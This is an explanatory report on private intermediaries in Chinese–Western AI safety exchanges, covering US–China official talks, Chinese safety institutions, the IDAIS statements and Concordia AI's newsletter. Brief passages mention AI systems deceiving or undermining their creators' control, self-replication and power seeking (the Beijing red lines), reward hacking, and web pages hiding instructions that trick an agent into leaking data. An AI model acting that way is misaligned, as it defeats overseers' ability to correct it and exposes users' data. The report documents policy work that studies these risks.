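# Nongovernmental Intermediaries in AI Safety Exchanges between China and the West

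## Why unofficial channels exist between Chinese and Western AI safety experts

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers in China and the West work on many of the same problems, but their governments seldom discuss the subject with each other. A few private organisations act as intermediaries, helping research, people and proposals move between the two groups of experts. They do not represent any government and cannot make commitments on a government's behalf. Two prominent intermediaries are the Safe AI Forum and Concordia AI. The Safe AI Forum is a nonprofit that runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, reports in English on Chinese safety work, hosts forums and tests AI models.

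Most of the exchange concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The experts worry about models that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. They also worry about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Harm of either kind could spread from one country to another, so each side has reason to want to know how the other is handling the risk.

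Diplomats classify talks between countries by who takes part. In Track I talks, officials meet officials and can commit their governments. In Track 1.5 talks, officials meet outside experts in an unofficial capacity, so they can hear or try out ideas without anyone mistaking them for policy. Track II talks include only nongovernmental experts, such as professors, think-tank staff, company researchers and retired diplomats. With China, the line between Track 1.5 and Track II is blurry because many of the Chinese experts work at universities and laboratories that the state funds or runs.

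Much of what the experts can share is about testing. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, used to judge the model's risks. Testers might, for example, ask a model several hundred questions about dangerous chemistry and score the answers. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, for instance by rewording the questions, giving the model software tools or training it further on the task. Testers who put too little effort into elicitation will underestimate what a model can do, so two teams can test the same model and reach different conclusions.

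Chinese developers release many of their best models as open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters and anyone can run and test them. A Western laboratory can therefore test such a model without contacting anyone in China. But the parameters alone don't show how the developer tested the model before release or which problems the developer found but did not fix, so the laboratory needs to talk to people to learn this.

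### An institute network without China

In late 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests frontier models and studies their risks. Other governments followed. In November 2024 ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has never belonged to the network, which its members renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

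*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to test models before release with Anthropic and OpenAI and, since May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. No Chinese developer is on that list. China has meanwhile been building its own institutions. In July 2026, one of its state think tanks launched an international initiative for sharing model tests, and 29 countries signed up to a World AI Cooperation Organization that China had proposed. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that none of the 29 is a major Western democracy.

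Both governments take part in the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 with all 193 member states. It is a forum for general debate, and some experts at a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues found the discussion abstract. It offers little help to testers in London and Shanghai who want to compare methods.

### Official talks between the United States and China

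Direct talks between the two governments could fill part of this gap. The record since 2024 is short:

- 14 May 2024, Geneva. American and Chinese officials held their first official talks devoted to AI.
- May 2024 to May 2026. No further AI safety dialogue took place between the governments, by the account of Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the subject as a fellow at the research organisation GovAI. Presidents Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
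- May 2026, Beijing. Presidents Trump and Xi announced a dialogue on AI safety. Kimmel, writing shortly before their September summit, still found the details "scant".
- September 2026, New York. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first round, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that it had begun by 21 September.
- Late September 2026, Washington. Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents and on a continuing dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, as reported by Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
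- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met again. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people in charge of major military actions that involve AI, though according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* no written statement from the talks contains the agreement.
- 27 November 2026. This was the reported date of the next round of the dialogue.

It is uncertain whether that last round took place. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described it as planned for later that month. The date comes from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, whose *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had formally confirmed it. This single advance report is evidence only that the meeting was planned.

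China's commerce ministry called the New York round the two countries' first dialogue on AI, which leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a reprint from the state broadcaster, reports more fully that He and Bessent held the first AI dialogue under the mechanism for trade consultations. So in 2026 the subject moved to the officials who negotiate tariffs. That probably helped it get onto the agenda, since the two governments were already meeting about trade, but it also ties AI safety to the trade dispute. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

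The official dialogue is due to cover some of the topics that the unofficial experts already discuss. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Chinese version of the agenda appears in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a reprint from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with ties to the state broadcaster. It begins with what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. It then covers rules for the incident channel, such as which events a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. People close to the Chinese negotiating team told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the two sides had left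 the specifics for November.

If officials really do work through that agenda, the case for unofficial channels gets weaker. It may not vanish, partly because official channels between these governments break easily. Kimmel notes that China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Kimmel also notes that when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary called his counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line, and the Chinese side did not connect the call. An incident channel for AI could fail in the same way. A meeting of professors is a less obvious target in a diplomatic dispute, though Beijing could still stop staff of state institutions from travelling.

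The other reason is that the two governments lack expertise. Kimmel points out that both are still recruiting people who understand frontier AI, and much of the knowledge is in companies, universities and safety organisations. He suggests that Washington ask such groups for public comments before the talks, as it did for its new trade board with China. Yuyuan Tantian's article also draws on conversations with core participants in Track II talks and with third-party groups that travel between the two countries.

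Kimmel also asked veterans of official US–China dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden, and participants in current Track II work on AI safety, to rate how valuable and how feasible an official dialogue would be on each of twelve topics. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The veterans gave only two topics a better than 50 percent chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The Track II participants were more hopeful on nearly every topic. This may be because they know the technical common ground better, or because they have never had to negotiate a text with Chinese officials. Kimmel suggests starting with threats that can be discussed technically and on which the two governments' interests roughly agree, such as the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons.

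### The Chinese institutions on the other end

The Chinese government has spread AI safety work across existing institutions, so a Western institute has no single counterpart there. Intermediaries are useful partly because they know which institution does what. Six of these institutions come up repeatedly.

- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the official counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a network of Chinese institutions, launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris.
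- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institute. It built OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluations, and SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.
- The Beijing Academy of AI, also government-backed, develops advanced models. Its yearly conference has included a forum on AI safety with foreign speakers such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and it has worked closely with the International Dialogues.
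- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the body behind the July 2026 initiative on sharing model tests. Its Fangsheng platform checks AI outputs for gender bias and violent content, and also for offences against "public order and morality".
- Beijing-AISI, in full the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is a research institute under the scientist Zeng Yi. Despite the short name it is not China's national institute.
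- Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance studies policy. It runs a yearly forum for Chinese and foreign experts and takes part in Track II meetings, and its leaders have repeatedly voiced concern about extreme risks from AI.

The details on Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy, CAICT and the Tsinghua institute come from *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. IAPS researchers searched public sources for Chinese bodies that did similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes. China had not named a counterpart at the time.

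CnAISDA, based at Tsinghua, has since given foreigners an official point of contact, but its role differs from that of the British and American institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not itself test frontier models. Several member institutions do run tests, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy, though Singer and colleagues add that the quality and nature of those tests is sometimes unclear. CnAISDA's leaders say they have official support, and the three researchers believe them but could not establish its exact relationship with the government. Its well-connected figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

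### How many unofficial dialogues there are, and of what kind

Concordia AI counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West, according to Kimmel. This number is a fair guide to the size of the field, although Concordia AI is itself active in that field. The count covers dialogues with the West as a whole, so the number strictly between Americans and Chinese may be smaller. It does not include other contacts, such as newsletters.

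Unofficial contacts fall into roughly four types. One is scientists' meetings, where senior researchers argue about what the risks are and sometimes sign a joint text. The Safe AI Forum's International Dialogues are an example, and participants sign a consensus statement at the end.

Think-tank security dialogues bring together former officials, retired officers and international relations scholars, usually to discuss military AI and the danger of accidental war. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run one since 2019.

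Company contacts are the hardest to count because firms have little reason to publicise them. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had taken part in unpublicised meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023.

Translation services, which do not hold talks, collect what Chinese regulators, laboratories and scholars publish and explain it to readers who do not know the language or the institutions. Concordia AI is mainly a translation service. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, published four numbered briefs between 10 September and 29 October 2026, on subjects ranging from a new Chinese safety framework to export controls on AI. After Trump and Xi announced their dialogue in May, the newsletter published a round-up of Chinese experts' reactions by 22 May. The organisation also publishes a yearly report on the state of AI safety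 in China.

Concordia AI does not fit the type neatly. It is partly a convener of meetings. In July 2026 it hosted a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with speakers including Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's State Council. It also runs a platform that tests frontier models for risk, which is the work of an AI safety institute and falls under none of the four types.

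## The Safe AI Forum and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, organised a dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists in the English countryside. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk worked on it with FAR.AI and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run four more dialogues since. According to their profiles on FAR.AI's website, Heide had studied Chinese AI progress and policy at GovAI, and before that Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a think tank in Berlin, and at two smaller firms. McGurk had led a team of engineers at Meta and worked as a technology consultant at Deloitte.

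The Forum began as a "fiscally sponsored" project of FAR.AI, an established charity that lent it legal status and handled its money. Both organisations meant this to be temporary. Once the Forum had its own status as a tax-exempt American charity, it began moving its work out of FAR.AI, which announced on 1 May 2025 in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) that the move was complete. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity. He had signed the first three consensus statements and later signed the fourth.

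Between dialogues, the staff run workshops, research AI governance and advise other nonprofits, according to Safe AI Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum also publishes the China AI Bulletin. Some of the research is done through MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. According to MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, one theme is how countries could classify and report AI incidents, investigate them jointly and talk to each other in a crisis. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on raises much the same questions. The same MATS entry lists one mentor, Yawen Duan, as affiliated with Concordia AI but describes him as a senior researcher at the Safe AI Forum. He may have changed jobs, but the overlap shows how small this field is.

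Staff also visit Chinese institutions. On 6 March 2026, Heide and several colleagues went to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, where people from CnAISDA and CAICT joined the meeting. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026) describes talks by a Tsinghua professor on regulating AI that imitates people, by Emmie Hine of the Forum on regulating frontier AI under existing rules, and by three visiting researchers on designing possible international agreements and checking that countries comply with them. The institute reported no joint text or agreement. That month Heide also led a delegation that held a seminar at Tsinghua's College of AI, whose dean is Andrew Yao.

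### How a dialogue works

Before the Forum existed, Heide and two co-authors offered advice to organisers of such dialogues in *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), based on comparable past meetings, research on Track II diplomacy and their own experience. The usual precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* makes the comparison directly, but Noema is the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice dialogue.

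Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who is now a professor at Tsinghua. All four also attended the fifth. How the other participants are chosen is not public. In their accounts of the meetings, neither the Forum nor its hosts explain who draws up the guest list, who declined to come, or whether Chinese participants from state institutions needed permission.

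Four of the 19 people who signed the first statement worked at Chinese institutions, compared with 13 of 24 in Beijing and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. Most signatories are academics. Some work for AI companies, including Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. A few are officials, such as Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, who signed in Venice, so the dialogues are not strictly Track II.

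The Forum co-hosts each meeting with one or more local partners. Its partner in Beijing was the Beijing Academy of AI, and its partners in Shanghai were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads. Government-backed partners can probably arrange things that a small American charity could not, such as a session with senior Chinese officials. The hosts have not published how they divide the work or the costs.

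The meetings last two to four days, and participants spend the first part on discussion and on writing a statement. In Beijing they discussed research and regulation for one day and finished the statement by the end of that day. In Venice the statement took up the first half of the event, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Nobody has published who writes the first draft or whether participants see one before they travel. The Beijing statement is about 600 words long and covers weapons, market access, audits and research budgets, so the organisers probably brought a draft. For Venice and London, Tsinghua published the English text as the original and the Chinese as an official translation.

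People can sign the statements without having been in the room when they were drafted. Three of the Chinese signatories in Venice, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, had joined remotely, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), published by Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, came only on the second day and also signed. Signatories give their names and job titles, but the statements don't commit their employers to anything.

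After drafting a statement, the scientists usually present it to people with more power. In Beijing they met senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI wrote in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", but it did not name them, and they have not given their own account. In Shanghai the scientists again met senior officials and company executives, and in Venice they met mostly Western and international policy figures. Tsinghua's reports on London describe no such session.

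The discussions are private. The organisers publish the final text, the signatories and a short summary with the session topics, but not drafts, objections or the names of participants who would not sign. This probably lets participants speak more freely, especially those who work for a state. Outsiders also cannot tell which sentences everyone believed from the start and which stayed in the text only because somebody weakened them.

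### The five meetings

Accounts of the first meeting differ on where and when it took place. The Forum calls it IDAIS-Oxford, using the initials of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and its website dates it to 31 October 2023, the day the organisers published the statement. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group at Berkeley, places the meeting "earlier this month" at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, gives the dates as 18–20 October.

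The table's details for the next three meetings come from the organisers' website, IDAIS. The details for London come from *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), by Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR. Geoffrey Hinton, who appears three times, is a University of Toronto computer scientist who has won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize.

| Meeting | Dates and place | Partners | Leading signatories, Western institutions | Leading signatories, Chinese institutions |
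| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023, Ditchley Park | FAR.AI (organiser), Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024, Aman Summer Palace | Beijing Academy of AI | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Yao, Zhang, Fu Ying, Xue Lan |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024, Casa dei Tre Oci | Berggruen Institute | Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Mary Robinson | Yao, Fu, Xue, Tang Jie (Zhipu AI) |
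| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Sam Bowman | Yao, Zhang, Fu, Xue |
| London | 17–19 April 2026, Royal Society | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Bengio, Russell | Yao, Zhang |

### Oxford and Beijing: the red lines

The Oxford signatories mainly wanted governments to be able to see what developers were doing. They asked for compulsory registration of models above a certain capability level, including copies and derivatives of open-source models. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents, and require developers to share their risk assessments with the authorities. They called for "clear red lines" but did not say what these were. Anyone running a system that crossed one, they said, should have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. They also said that leading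 developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and that governments should fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion.

Five months later in Beijing, the participants wrote the red lines down. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five, which the signatories described as a partial list:

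- Replication or improvement. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help.
- Power seeking. No AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Weapons. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
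- Cyberattacks. No AI system should be able to carry out by itself a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception. No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The lines on replication, weapons, cyberattacks and deception concern a system's capabilities, which a laboratory can test through elicitation. The line on power seeking concerns a system's behavior, and a test can cover only the situations that the testers think of. Testing for the other four lines depends on the one on deception, because the results would mean little if a model could reliably fool its testers.

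None of the lines sets a numerical threshold. "Unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are vague enough that testers could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed a line. The signatories knew that the lines needed more work and asked for methods to turn them into usable tests "prior to there being a meaningful risk of them being crossed".

The Beijing text has more on enforcement than the Oxford one. Countries would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and a country could sell AI in global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. The text replaces the demand to shut down every copy of a dangerous system with a looser request that governments have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", and it keeps the target of a third of research budgets.

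### Venice: three proposals

The Beijing signatories had promised to add to the list at later dialogues, but in Venice they left it unchanged and worked instead on the institutions needed to enforce it. Their main message was that AI safety is a "global public good", a phrase that had already appeared in the Oxford statement. They also asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

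Their first proposal was for emergency preparedness. Each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. They would agree on rules for registering models and reporting incidents, on "tripwires" that trigger a response, and on contingency plans. The international body could later set standards for checking that countries comply, with market access as an incentive.

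The second proposal, which the signatories called a safety assurance framework, adds early-warning thresholds, capability levels that suggest a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, while the developer of a model above them would have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by quantitative analysis, that would convince other scientists that the system is safe. Makers of other safety-critical technology commonly do the same. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

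The third proposal was for research on verification. A government that agrees to limit its own AI developers needs a way to check that a rival is doing the same, and neither will want foreign inspectors to copy its best models. The signatories therefore asked for methods that confirm a claim without exposing the secrets behind it. These could include audits, record-keeping software and mechanisms built into AI chips. New global funds would pay for the research, and the signatories wanted these funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development, a vaguer target than a third.

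### Shanghai: deception and human control

By July 2025 the participants were discussing deception as something current systems do. The Shanghai statement says that "some AI systems today already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. The organisers report that the text supports this with examples and case studies.

The signatories asked that developers be required to provide safety assurance, including rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. They asked countries to agree on "global verifiable red lines" for things AI must never do, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also asked researchers to develop systems that are "safe by design", with safety built in from the start instead of added later.

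The proposals for red lines and an international body came from the earlier dialogues in Beijing and Venice. The emphasis on design was newer and follows from the concern about deception. If a model can hide its behaviour from its testers, testing the finished model is a weak safeguard, so it makes sense to work on how developers build models.

### London: cyberattacks and biological misuse

The London statement, from April 2026, is much narrower and more practical. It covers the risk that people outside governments will use AI to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The signatories say the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, while the Oxford signatories referred only to "leading AI nations".

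They also forecast that, on current trends, non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year (by around April 2027). They expected the same pattern to unfold more slowly in biology. In two years, they noted, frontier models had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments.

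The signatories asked governments to urgently protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. They also called on governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability at which testing before release becomes compulsory and a developer may have to delay the release. The signatories wanted a legal agreement for this because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. They recommended that trusted defenders get early access to powerful models so that they can fix security holes first, and that countries share signs of AI-enabled attacks.

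The signatories' requests on biology depend on how a company releases its models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can check users' identities and watch for misuse, but it loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, and it cannot recall the model afterwards. The signatories therefore asked developers of open-weight models to remove dangerous biological material from the data before training. They called this one of the few measures available and admitted that it would not be enough alone. The request probably affects Chinese developers most, because they release many open-weight models. The signatories also wanted countries to coordinate on compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, so that suppliers catch anyone who tries to buy the parts of a pathogen.

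The English and Chinese versions of the statement differ in places. In English, "non-state actors" includes criminal groups and other nongovernmental entities that have the intent and capacity to misuse AI. In Chinese, it means actors without government authorisation, whose motives include ideology and profit. A criminal gang that works with a government's approval fits the English definition but arguably not the Chinese one, which could matter if officials borrowed the wording. The closing appeal also differs, in what looks like a translator's mistake. The English cites trillions of dollars and millions of lives, while the Chinese cites hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

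### What the signatories asked of evaluators

All five statements depend on testing, but the signatories wanted different things from it each time. At Oxford they asked for independent auditors to examine both a developer's information security and the safety of its models. They also wanted developers to predict how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. This is clever because a developer whose predictions are wrong does not understand its own model, even if the model passes the test.

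In Beijing the signatories said developers should have to show that a system will not cross a red line. Evidence could come from thorough evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signatories also wanted more red-teaming, and more automation of evaluations so that testing could keep up with new models.

The signatories in Venice were more sceptical about testing. They wrote that it gives only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model", so they wanted safety cases as well. Auditors would need access to a developer's staff, systems and records. The signatories also wanted countries to make their frameworks comparable, so that each could accept the others' results. The Venice statement describes a more demanding job for evaluators than any of the other statements, and it assumes a lot of contact between testers in different countries.

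The London signatories gave evaluators the clearest tasks. They asked testers to measure whether a model helps with cyberattacks and whether it gives experts and non-experts meaningful help with biological misuse. They also wanted the relevant authorities to get early access to the riskiest models, under a tiered system like the one laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. But each leading country would build this capacity for itself, and the signatories included neither the international audit proposed in Beijing nor the mutual recognition proposed in Venice. Britain and China could therefore each do everything the signatories asked of evaluators without any contact between their testers.

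The London text also no longer includes a spending target or a proposal for an international body to bring regulators together. It does not use the term "red lines", and it mentions loss of control only as a future risk for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

The simplest explanation is that the organisers chose a narrower topic in 2026, which would not require any signatory of the earlier statements to have changed their mind. The participants may also have decided to focus on what Washington and Beijing could accept. Neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have these tools, whereas a red line would restrict the governments' own companies. Kimmel's advice to officials was similar. Since the discussions are private, it is hard to know which explanation is right.

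The signatories have not said whether any AI system has crossed one of the Beijing lines. In Shanghai they said that some systems already undermine their creators' control, which is close to the line on deception. In London they said that some frontier models can carry out offensive cyber operations that used to take specialists weeks. These operations may not cross the Beijing line on cyberattacks, which covers only attacks that a system carries out by itself and that cause serious harm. The Beijing signatories wanted methods in place before there was any real risk, but these do not seem to have been ready in time, since two years later the London signatories were still asking leading countries to build the capacity to test for cyberattack capabilities.

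## Concordia AI's reports, meetings and model tests

Brian Tse, the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI (安远AI), took part in the Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 and signed its statement. Concordia AI also holds its own meetings, writes reports, tests models and briefs foreign companies.

### Founder, staff and legal form

Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), his profile for a Singapore government conference on AI. He became an affiliate of GovAI and a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies. GovAI's *Brian Tse* calls his organisation Concordia Consulting, probably an earlier name. According to that profile, he had studied at Harvard, Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong. He had also written the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, which sets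 out OpenAI's principles, and advised several writers on AI about publishing in China.

Concordia AI describes itself as a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore in Brian Tse's biography for *AI Governance in Singapore*, a public event. The host of The Cognitive Revolution introduces it the same way in *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Tse. The term usually means a business with a social purpose, so it doesn't show whether Concordia AI is legally a company or a nonprofit. The Safe AI Forum must file a public return every year because it is a tax-exempt American charity, but calling an organization a social enterprise creates no such duty. The Bush China Foundation's profile *Brian Tse* calls Concordia AI a "startup" instead, and says Tse has advised some of the world's leading AI firms and think tanks, without naming any.

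Tse's Singapore biography lists him as an adviser on AI governance to the World AI Conference, the yearly event in Shanghai that the Chinese government backs, and as an expert member of China's AI Industry Alliance. These posts probably help Concordia AI get a platform at the conference and hear early what Chinese companies are planning, but they also tie Tse to bodies his staff write about.

The best-known staff member after Tse is Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees the international work. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, she manages Concordia AI's dealings with the United Nations, the global AI summits and Track II dialogues. She previously worked with Wang Jisi, a scholar of international relations at Peking University. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad write most of the newsletter, and a technical team works on model testing.

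### The newsletter

*AI Safety in China* usually splits an item into what happened and what it implies. Readers who don't know the Chinese system probably get the most from the implications, which assess how much weight an announcement carries.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) covers that year's World AI Conference, which released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. They include shared testing platforms, with countries accepting one another's results, and a global framework for sharing information on threats. As written, this is close to what the scientists in Venice had asked for ten months earlier. Concordia AI called the plan's practical impact uncertain because the conference had issued it rather than the central government, and nobody had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out.

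Concordia AI also reported a remark by Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre at China's main economic planning ministry. Huo told the conference that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, this was the first time an official had publicly confirmed government support. Singer and colleagues' only source for it had been CnAISDA's leaders.

Concordia AI's writers were less impressed by the voluntary safety commitments that Chinese companies had signed. CAICT and the AI Industry Alliance announced that five more companies, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, had joined the original 17. They also published 43 common practices for meeting the commitments. Although Tse belonged to the alliance, his staff found the disclosures "relatively generic", with little detail on what any single company did. They also noticed that one commitment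 had become vaguer. The December 2024 version named AI agents and robots as subjects for safety research, while the new one referred to risks in "frontier fields" without defining them.

The newsletter's reporting sometimes complicates Tse's own argument. Tse's opinion piece for *Time*, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, attacked the idea that America can neglect safety because China does. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covers a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted loss of control as a possible risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it judged it unlikely to happen soon. The same think tank had tested AI models that write code and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Together, the two pieces suggest that Chinese institutions take some AI risks seriously now and expect to deal with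 others later.

The newsletter covers a wide range of topics. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, for example, covers the alarm in China over OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own computers. In mid-March 2026, China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that web pages could hide instructions that trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's civilian intelligence service, issued guidance titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the software's lobster mascot. The phrase passed a million views on the social network RedNote. A foreign analyst searching official documents for "AI safety" would probably have missed this guidance.

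In autumn 2026, several briefs listed by Concordia AI covered what Chinese developers do inside their companies. They describe a new safety department at ByteDance, the staged release of Zhipu's model GLM-5.3, limits on the help Moonshot's Kimi gives with cyberattacks, and DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, where an AI agent finds a way to score well on a task without doing it properly. None of this can be learned from a model's published parameters, so a translator adds most through this kind of reporting.

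### The yearly reports

Concordia AI has published four editions of *State of AI Safety in China*. The first came out in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, where Tse shared it with other attendees. The second came out on 14 May 2024, the day American and Chinese officials met in Geneva. The 2025 edition covers May 2024 to June 2025. The fourth came out on 14 July 2026, with an interactive website. In 2025 Concordia AI also published a similar report on Singapore.

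*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a set of 107 slides, covers a field whose Chinese name, 人工智能安全, can mean either AI safety or AI security. Safety concerns the harm that AI systems might do through accidents or misuse, while security concerns attacks on the systems themselves, such as the theft of a model's parameters. The report uses "safety/security" wherever the Chinese is ambiguous. It leaves out autonomous weapons, data security and the physical protection of AI facilities, but includes the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons.

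This choice matters because a Chinese official who promises to strengthen 人工智能安全 may mean preventing loss of control of AI or keeping banned content out of chatbots. A report that counted every use of the term would make China look far more worried about extreme risks than it is. The 2024 report found that Chinese industry associations were mostly working on content and data security, and that the AI policies of China's three largest AI hubs aimed primarily at faster development.

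To measure research, the authors collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. They included only work on large models or on AI models for science, and sorted the papers into types such as alignment (making a system pursue the goals its designers intend), robustness (keeping it reliable under attack) and interpretability (explaining what happens inside it). They found an average of nearly 15 papers a month in the last six months of the period, up from six a month in the previous seven months. That makes roughly 130 papers in all.

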